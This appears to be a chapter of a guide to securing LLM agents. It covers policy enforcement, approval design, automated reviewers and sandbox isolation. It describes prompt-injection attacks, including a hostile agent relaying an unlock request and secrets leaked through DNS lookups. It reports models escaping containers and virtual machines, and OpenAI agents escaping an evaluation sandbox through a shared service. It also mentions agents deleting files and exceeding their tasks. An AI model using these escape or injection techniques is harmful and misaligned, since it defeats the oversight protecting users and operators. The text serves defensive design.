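In mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea in a system called SEAgent. An administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Other labels show whether the tool's output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. Agents and document databases get labels too.

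While a task runs, SEAgent builds a graph of the tools, agents and databases that have passed information to one another. Its rules apply to paths through this graph. One rule blocks a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity if unverified external content came earlier on the path. SEAgent's method is a coarser form of information-flow control because it tracks calls instead of individual values.

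Paths are useful when several agents work together. In one demonstration, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier. The agent does not have permission to unlock the front door, but it messages the smart-lock agent, which does. Each agent makes only calls that its own permissions allow, so checking the agents one at a time reveals nothing wrong. SEAgent blocks the unlocking because the path starts at an unverified agent.

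On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. None succeeded against SEAgent, on either AgentDojo or InjecAgent, another injection benchmark. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block.

SEAgent was tested on a version of API-Bank that merged each conversation into one request. It wrongly blocked none of the tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% of those with three or more. Both of the wrongly blocked tasks used Wikipedia as an unverified source before a sensitive action. On the original conversations, 68.29% of tool calls were correct with SEAgent's memory component switched on, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Most of the loss came from tasks with two tools, where the share fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. The multi-agent tests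 of usefulness ran without the policies, and the defence of the smart lock was tested in a single case study.

SEAgent would need changes to suit the invoice assistant. The rule above would block every payment that followed from an email, as a strict label policy would, so the company would have to add an exception, similar to an endorsement, for amounts the gateway has checked. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, which is the opposite of default deny. Under some rules, SEAgent can prompt the user for a decision, and the user can then allow the same path permanently, so an administrator's restrictions may weaken over time.

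### Separation of duties

Companies often require one employee to prepare a payment and another to release it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a software version of this rule for an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries out allowed actions, and an auditor later reviews the records. The agent has no write access to the gate, its policy or the records. The agent can submit a proposal as ordinary command text or as a structured request that lists the operation, file paths and arguments. With a structured request, the gate doesn't have to interpret command syntax.

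This test assumes a much stronger attacker than the injection benchmarks do. The agent itself is hostile and tries to disguise forbidden operations. The attack rates below cover 117 such attempts, and the last column covers 54 ordinary tasks.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% | 0% |
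| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for all of the last improvement and all of the refused tasks. For example, the gate allowed the agent to write files in a temporary folder, but the sandbox blocked those writes. Making the two sets of limits match should recover some of the lost tasks.

The final row comes partly from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The two results nearly match mostly by luck, because the model also predicted five successes, but for five different attacks. Jing was the study's only author and used one Windows machine, so other systems could give quite different rates.

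The findings about approvals apply more broadly. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action, so the agent could swap the file before it ran. The executor now compares the file's exact contents with what the gate approved, which raised the share of attacks on the approval step that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The agent could also reuse an old approval until Jing made each one valid only once. An approval for the invoice assistant should likewise fix the payee, amount and order number, and allow only one payment.

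Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. Another defect made two types of request fail every time, and these failures looked like strict security in the overall figures. When eight processes wrote to the audit log at once, 31.32% of the entries were lost. A file lock fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

The study also tested whether models could enforce the rules themselves. It told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission because the study assumed the agent would approve its own request, so they overstate the danger when a person answers instead. Regardless of that assumption, the models were inconsistent. Even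 at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five runs agreed on only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The policy gate, by contrast, always gives the same answer to the same request under the same policy and records.

### Who writes the policy?

The finance department can write the rule for the invoice assistant because it knows what a legitimate payment looks like. It is harder to write a rule for a general assistant, whose tasks need different permissions. Shi and colleagues compare the requests "email Alice an update" and "summarize unread emails". The first needs permission to send email. If the assistant also has that permission during the second, an injection in one of the messages could make it send private data to a stranger. A fixed policy must therefore either block the update or leave the assistant open to this attack while it summarizes.

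Browsers handle a related problem when a running web page loads new code. The site's owner decides in advance which sources may supply scripts, and the browser confines content from elsewhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no equivalent of the site's owner. The instructions it finds during a task often come from sources that are hard to identify.

A language model can write a policy for each task, as in Progent, and the results suggest that it often does this well. But the enforcement software will apply the policy even if it is bad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a policy written by a model comes with no guarantee, because no formal specification defines which actions the task should permit. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on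 correct and complete policies. People make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and hostile tool results may cause an update that loosens a policy. The solver detects such an update, but this helps only if the approver rejects it.

An organisation can combine fixed and generated policies. Progent checks the fixed rules first, and a generated rule can't allow a call that they forbid. However, a call that the fixed rules explicitly allow never reaches the generated policy, so the fixed rules should allow very little outright.

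Even a correct policy may apply at the wrong level. The finance department thinks in terms of payments, but an agent with a command line could use a script to bypass the payments tool, and the operating system would detect only a network connection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap. The company can close this gap for the invoice assistant by giving the bank credentials only to the gateway.

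### Checking a generated policy

Researchers have made good progress on enforcing a formal policy once it exists. Translating a request into such a policy is the weak step, and most systems leave it to a model whose output nobody validates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a test for the translation, called mutual entailment. Let *N* be the request in natural language and *P* the formal policy. For every action *a* and every state *s* that the system can reach:

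*P* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *N* permits *a* in *s*

If *P* permits something that *N* doesn't, the policy is too broad. If *N* permits something that *P* doesn't, the policy is too narrow and the task may fail.

Deciding what *N* permits is difficult. A clerk might tell the assistant to "pay this month's invoices from our regular suppliers". "This month" could mean the invoice date or the due date, and the company may never have defined "regular". A solver can prove that a policy never pays more than an order's unpaid balance, because both amounts have exact meanings, but it can't prove that three orders a year make a supplier regular. Any automated judge of the clerk's meaning can be wrong, and no method yet reliably bounds how often.

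The paper divides the unsolved work into three problems:

- **Grounding** means giving the words in a request exact definitions that a policy can use, such as a list of regular suppliers.
- **Checkability** means restricting the form of requests or policies until a comparison between them becomes reliable. The clerk might choose a supplier and a date range from a form, for example, at the cost of some flexibility.
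- **Synthesis** means producing the policy together with a limit on how far it can depart from the request, and keeping that limit valid as the task changes.

Until someone solves these problems, a company can check a generated policy against limits written by people. Progent's solver compares a new policy with the previous one, and the same method could compare the new policy with the finance department's payment rule. If the generated policy permits nothing that the rule forbids, no mistake by the policy model can authorise a payment to an unregistered supplier or one above an order's unpaid balance. The policy could still authorise a wrong payment within those limits, such as one to Alder Print when the clerk meant Northgate.

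## When should a person or a second model approve an action?

An approval step gives a person or a second model a chance to notice a permitted but mistaken payment, such as the one to Alder Print, before the money moves. The approver must decide independently of the agent that proposed the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

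Approval by a person or a second model matters most when an action's effect is irreversible, costly or outside the task. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Typically, the model deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary directory. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with both the sandbox and the automated reviewer off.

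### What an approver has to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the invoice assistant. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To spot the problem, the approver has to connect the file to the rows it came from and to the user's restriction.

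The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
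| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen added no new facts, but it stated in one sentence what the action would do given the earlier steps, and linked that sentence to the evidence. It took its facts from a trusted log rather than the agent's own account. Its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with this screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they may pay less attention at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

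An approver also may not be able to tell what a coding agent's command does from its text. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show just the raw command on one line. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command to delete old build files and recompile. It deletes only those files in one project, but in another it deletes the source code because a file in the project defines "clean" differently.

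The Caper system takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command in a sandbox without network access. A reviewing model then gets a short report of the observed effects, such as changed files, credentials read and attempted connections. If the model refuses approval, Caper restores the snapshot. On 682 tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems. On tasks where a tool concealed the harm, the rate was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

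A company can't rehearse a bank transfer in this way, because restoring a snapshot doesn't bring the money back. But the payments gateway can work out the transfer's effect in advance. It can show the clerk the payee and account from the vendor register, the amount, the order's unpaid balance, the clerk's original request and the supplier's email that the amount came from.

### Approval fatigue

Users of coding agents approve almost every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves 99.1% of requests.

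An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the same commands. People may be more careful with their own data than the testers, who had nothing of their own at stake, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell as prompts accumulated. The testers would also have added little as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

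People also approve too much in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance, went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules, and when asked about an action that went beyond the request, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

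Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since users are free to widen their own task. A clerk who spends the company's money has less freedom to do so, so how well a rule that requires the clerk's approval protects the company depends on how carefully the clerk checks each request.

### One approval for many actions

Many users try to avoid approval prompts by answering once for all later cases. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, so in practice they allowed almost anything.

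A reused approval is weak because the user judged one action, with specific arguments, at a particular moment. Suppose the clerk approves a £4,800 payment to Northgate and ticks a box to allow all later payments. The next request may have a different payee and amount, and the assistant may have read a hostile email in the meantime. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* states that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control" and requires approval each time an action would otherwise break the isolation rules.

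A system should not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

A reusable approval is safer if its scope is narrow. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a specific set of resources, whereas the ordinary version unlocks the whole tool. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an even narrower option in Codex. If a user overrides a refusal, the override covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

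### Two model reviewers in use

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that answers most of these requests in the user's place. By 12 November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI released auto-review for Codex in April. The table uses the figures each developer published at launch.

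| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, and actions that narrow user rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and tool settings already allow |
| Triggers review | Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, tool calls that need approval, and visits to new websites |
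| Reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages, tool results and the exact request, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Wrongly blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Missed | 17% of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped; 5.7% of synthetic data thefts | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping; 0.7% of synthetic injections |
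| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, because each developer tested its own product on its own cases. With only 52 real cases, auto mode's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Auto-review may also have been right to block some of the requests that users approved, given how readily users approve them.

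The reviewers differ most in their inputs. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its reviewer so that they can't sway its decision, and withholds tool results because they can contain injections. The reviewer therefore can't always trace where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Codex's reviewer can read the tool result that supplied the number and run its own read-only checks, but it also has to read untrusted text.

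Anthropic's reviewer uses two stages to balance misses against wrong blocks. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

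Anthropic later gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Vague requests may be much harder for the reviewer. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions in tests with deliberately ambiguous requests.

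Even a low rate of wrong blocks can tire a person who has to check every block. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, auto mode would correctly block about 8 actions in every 10,000 and wrongly block about 40, based on its launch figures, so five of every six blocks would be false alarms. Both products therefore send a refusal back to the agent with a reason, and the agent often finds a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, the reviewer examined 720 and refused 7. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and had to ask the user in 3.

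### Guard or security boundary?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that enforcement can't depend on a model. If that's right, neither reviewer can be the security boundary. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI accept much of this. They don't expect systems like auto-review ever to provide deterministic guarantees, and they don't claim that auto-review protects against a model that strategically hides its intent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using probabilistic checks to complement fixed limits, not to replace them.

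The argument for model reviewers is that they do better than the human reviewers they replace. Cat Wu of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, says the risks from injection and data theft are far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports this for obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm.

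A reviewer can also judge context. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because it went beyond the request. A fixed rule could ban that role, but then the agent couldn't assign it when someone needed it.

Manual prompts have weaknesses that opponents of model reviewers also need to address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself warns, in its "human weak link" principle, that users may misunderstand a prompt and let a malicious program through. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and model reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

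The two sides are partly answering different questions. A reviewer that misses 7% or 17% of dangerous actions can be much better than a person who misses 86%, and still not be reliable enough to guard something the company must not lose even once. The harm from a mistaken approval also depends on the reviewer's role in the system. If an action runs only when both the policy and the reviewer allow it, a mistaken approval leaves the company no worse off than the policy alone would. Codex's reviewer instead decides on exceptions to the sandbox, so a mistaken approval lets that action run outside it.

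Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### Sorting the actions

An architect can decide how much approval each action needs by asking these questions in order:

1. Is this something the agent should never do? If so, forbid it, and let no approval override the ban. NVIDIA recommends such bans for changes to an agent's own configuration files.
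2. Could a single mistake cause harm that the company can't reverse or afford? If so, a person should approve each instance.
3. Does the right decision depend on context that no rule captures? If so, a model should review the action and pass doubtful cases to a person.
4. If none of these applies, the action can run automatically within the policy.

For the invoice assistant, the rule could give these results:

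| Treatment | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Look up the purchase order that an invoice cites | It changes nothing, and the database already limits what the assistant can read |
| Model-reviewed | Send a supplier a reply in free text | With flow labels in place, the main risk is a wrong or rude reply, which a clerk can correct later |
| Human-approved | Release a payment above £2,000 | The company may not get the money back |
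| Forbidden | Change a supplier's bank account in the vendor register | A false entry would defeat the gateway's payee check for every later payment |

Payments below £2,000 can run automatically if they pass the gateway's checks, because the daily limit caps the total loss. The right threshold depends partly on how many requests a clerk can study properly. If dozens arrive each day, the company should raise the threshold and tighten the gateway's checks or daily limit to compensate. OpenAI similarly advises users of auto-review to fix the boundary first if too many routine actions need review.

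## How strongly must the agent's execution be isolated?

A payments gateway protects the company only if the agent's code has no other route to the bank, and requiring a clerk's approval does little if a script can act without it. The execution environment must therefore prevent code from bypassing these controls. How strongly it must isolate the code depends on what the agent can run and what the code could reach if the isolation failed.

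An agent that can only call a few fixed tools runs no code of its own, so the gateways in front of those tools provide most of the protection. This changes once the model can write programs. Suppose suppliers send spreadsheets, and the assistant's reader writes short scripts to extract the line items. A script can attempt anything the machine permits, whether or not the company has defined a tool for it. NVIDIA points out that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the resulting process does, and that attackers often reach a restricted program through a permitted one. An operating-system limit applies to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

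### Levels of isolation

Programs get files, memory and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The first five levels below differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel and other software the agent's code can reach.

| Level | What it shares with the host | What must fail for code to get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions on a process | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | The rules, if they are too broad, or the kernel | Very little delay, but the rules must fit the work |
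| Container | The kernel | The container's settings, the software that runs it, or the kernel | A short start-up, and the project's software must be inside |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The host kernel, through a narrower set of requests | gVisor, then the restrictions around it | Slower file and network operations; some software won't run |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The processor, the virtualisation software and a few virtual devices | The virtualisation software, or the part of the host kernel that supports it | It starts its own kernel and offers few features |
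| Full virtual machine | The same, plus many more devices and often a display and folders | Any of these | A full start-up and more memory |
| Separate network | Only the gateways and services that both sides can reach | A gateway, a shared service, or a person who moves data across | Downloads and live data need a controlled route |

With operating-system restrictions or a container, the host's kernel handles the agent's requests. A container gives its processes a separate view of files, other processes and the network, but a flaw in the host's kernel can still expose the whole machine. gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles most requests itself, so hostile code has to break out of gVisor before it can attack much of the host's kernel. A virtual machine gives the code its own complete operating system, and a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the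 virtual machines.

The levels in the table don't form a simple ranking. A full virtual machine has more devices and features than a small one, and each gives an attacker more software to search for flaws. Network separation limits what an attacker can gain by escaping, so an architect can combine it with any of the other levels.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the practical tradeoffs of three of these levels. The claude.ai chat service runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files disappear after the session, so the user has no lasting workspace. Claude Code restricts processes on the developer's machine, which adds little delay. Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine because most of its users can't judge a shell command.

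In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid what ran inside it from companies' security monitoring software, which showed only one opaque process. Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards but have no live view.

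A boundary can save time too. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because most commands inside it no longer need approval. But a boundary that doesn't suit the work slows it down, as the refused tasks in Jing's Windows experiment showed.

### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often models can break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks included a known weakness in the container's settings, its supporting software or the kernel. An agent with a command line had to read a file outside the container. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped was still confined.

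GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on tasks that a security professional could solve within half an hour. They succeeded in 40% of the runs at the middle difficulty level and in none at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, though it could use up to 100 million tokens per run instead of 2.5 million. Many of the original runs cost only about $1.

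The researchers planted every weakness, so these rates don't show how often a patched and carefully configured container would fail. But the easiest escapes relied on common mistakes, such as giving a container far more privilege than it needs. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker containers as insufficient by default. They also cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

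Four months later, an ordinary hypervisor also failed. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security company told a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine on a Linux computer. The agent first used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel, which crashed the computer. The engineer counted this attempt as a win for the agent because a little more work would probably have completed the escape.

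After the engineer installed all available updates, the agent escaped using flaws that the software's developers had fixed, because the Linux distribution had not yet shipped those fixes. The engineer rebuilt the virtualisation software from its newest source code. Over roughly 12 hours, the agent found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again. Against Firecracker, the same model crashed the machine but did not escape, though the engineer thought it might have with more time.

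The test used one computer running an older version of Linux, and the agent was told to break out. Still, fixes already existed for the flaws the agent used in its first two successes, so patching quickly may matter as much as the choice of isolation level. Trail of Bits also recommends removing features the agent doesn't need, limiting how long it can run and starting each use in a fresh environment.

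### Why files and networks both need limits

If a sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open, the agent can still send out anything in its workspace, which often includes source code and access keys. An attacker could also use the open network to connect to the machine and explore it directly.

A sandbox's limits on network access and file writes depend on each other. If the sandbox blocks the network but lets the agent write anywhere, the agent can add an attacker's command to a file that the user's terminal runs automatically. The next time the user opens a terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox with the user's network access.

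A red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the model can't replace these limits. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included steps to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that check for a conflict with the user's intent found none, because the request came from the user. A file rule that hid the credentials or an egress rule that blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

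Egress control restricts where a system may send data or open connections. NVIDIA recommends that processes in a sandbox open no connection without approval, except to a narrow list of known destinations. A proxy outside the agent's control can enforce the list. A company can add bans that its individual users can't override.

The rules must also cover name lookups, which turn a web address into a numerical one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an attack on Claude Code that used these lookups. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown sites, but it ran one network diagnostic tool without asking. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent send secrets out through that tool's name lookups. NVIDIA therefore advises restricting lookups to designated servers.

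Even a correct list of approved destinations may permit too much. In the Cowork leak, files went to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own domain, which was on the list. Anthropic then began to think of each entry as permission to use every function that domain offers. It fixed the leak with a proxy that forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the session token issued to the virtual machine that sent it.

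The hypervisor and gVisor held up well, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself, which had received far less testing, failed. An architect should therefore keep custom parts of the boundary few and simple. The invoice assistant's spreadsheet scripts need no network access, so they need no list.

### NVIDIA's sandbox controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team published its guidance in January 2026, mainly for coding agents. It treats three controls as mandatory and recommends six more.

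| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict network connections | Mandatory | Prevents data theft and remote access to the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Stops the agent from planting code that runs later or outside the sandbox |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | These files can start programs that the sandbox doesn't cover |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides credentials and makes the machine harder to explore |
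| Sandbox the whole development environment | Recommended | Extensions and tool servers can otherwise run unconfined |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A kernel flaw inside does not directly open the host |
| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | An earlier approval may not fit a later request |
| Keep secrets outside and supply them only when needed | Recommended | The agent can't reveal a secret it never receives |
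| Clear out or replace the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Old code and credentials would otherwise pile up for an attacker to find |

Configuration files should have stricter protection than other files in the workspace because changing one can cause code to run. They may define commands that run automatically at certain events or that start a local tool server, and these programs often run outside the sandbox. Some contain instructions that the agent reads in every session. A poisoned file in a shared repository can also affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA therefore allows only direct edits by the user, and the agent may not change these files even with the user's approval.

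Blocking the agent's writes doesn't protect against a file that is already malicious when it arrives. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed input before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, a stranger's repository could run a command as soon as a developer opened it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the project's settings.

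A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the real credentials. Code inside sends a request without the secret, and the proxy checks the destination and adds the credential. Willison describes sandboxing software from November 2026 that combines this kind of credential replacement with a list of permitted hosts. Like having the harness attach credentials, using a proxy prevents theft of the credentials but not misuse.

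NVIDIA arranges permissions in tiers. The first is a company-wide ban on access to critical files, which no user can override. Next, the agent can read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. The company can then allow specific operations the work requires, such as reading one key. Any other operation is blocked unless the user approves it each time.

### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

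Claude Code originally let the agent read files but asked the user before every write, shell command or network connection. According to Anthropic, commands in its optional sandbox can by default read files but write only within the workspace, and they have no network access. This meets NVIDIA's requirements for writes and the network but not its recommendation on reads. Unless the user restricts reads, a hijacked command may be able to read credentials elsewhere on the machine, and only the network block stops it from sending them out.

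OpenAI's Codex also lets commands run without review inside its sandbox, which covers only Codex's own shell tool. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can get a command past that process. In Codex, requests to cross the sandbox boundary can go to the automated reviewer, which OpenAI recommends to its customers.

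Cowork's original design had no component that could grant an exception. The virtual machine exposed only the folder the user chose and Claude's own settings folder, and credentials stayed in the host's password store. Cowork can also mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent write but not delete. Anthropic has since moved local tool servers outside the virtual machine because some need to work with other programs on the host. Administrators now have to judge these servers like any other installed software.

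### The assumptions behind OpenAI's sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their isolated evaluation environment through a shared supporting service and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The environment had several security measures, but they relied on false assumptions.

The first assumption was that agents without a direct internet connection could not reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report explains that the package service existed so that containers would not have to contact public sites, but the service itself had internet access.

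OpenAI also assumed that separate containers would keep the agents apart. But the agents shared the package service's storage, and many used the same credential for it. Anything one agent stored there could reach another agent, even in a later run, so an agent's discoveries outlasted its sandbox.

A third assumption was that the sandbox had been tested well enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated it. The agents still found previously unknown flaws in the package service. This large, general-purpose product had become part of the trusted computing base without meeting the standard required of a security boundary.

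The containers also had to compensate for missing safeguards elsewhere. OpenAI had switched off some model-level protections to measure the models' full hacking ability. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT harness and system prompt made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors for the models' reasoning. It says the version in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors with this type of behaviour in mind.

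The evaluation gave the agents a reason to test their isolation. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their improvised messages. An architect can reduce this incentive by giving an agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a task.

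Staff also missed chances to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began to halt the runs on 19 July. By then, the agents had gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A monitoring tool isn't independent of the sandbox if code that escapes the sandbox can reach the tool's controls.

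### The redesign

OpenAI's new design assumes that any one workload, service or machine may fall to an attack. It has four main parts:

- **Virtual-machine sandboxes.** On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected container service to run in a small virtual machine. Its longer-term design requires virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted model code.
- **Two network layers.** One set of controls applies at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network boundary.
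- **Fewer shared services.** OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment. It is isolating, restricting or replacing other services that could provide a way around the boundary. High-risk work can get some internet content from a controlled cache, but it can't connect to the internet directly or through another service.
- **Fast shutdown.** Monitors aim to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding dangerous activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every run of a given type at once, and to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

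A second network layer helps most when it doesn't share weaknesses with the first. Suppose each layer has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If half of each layer's risk comes from a shared component, such as one login system for administrators, that chance rises to about 1%, which is 25 times as high. The figures are illustrative, but this difference is why OpenAI wants controls in different places, and why a second firewall would add much less protection if one account could reconfigure both.

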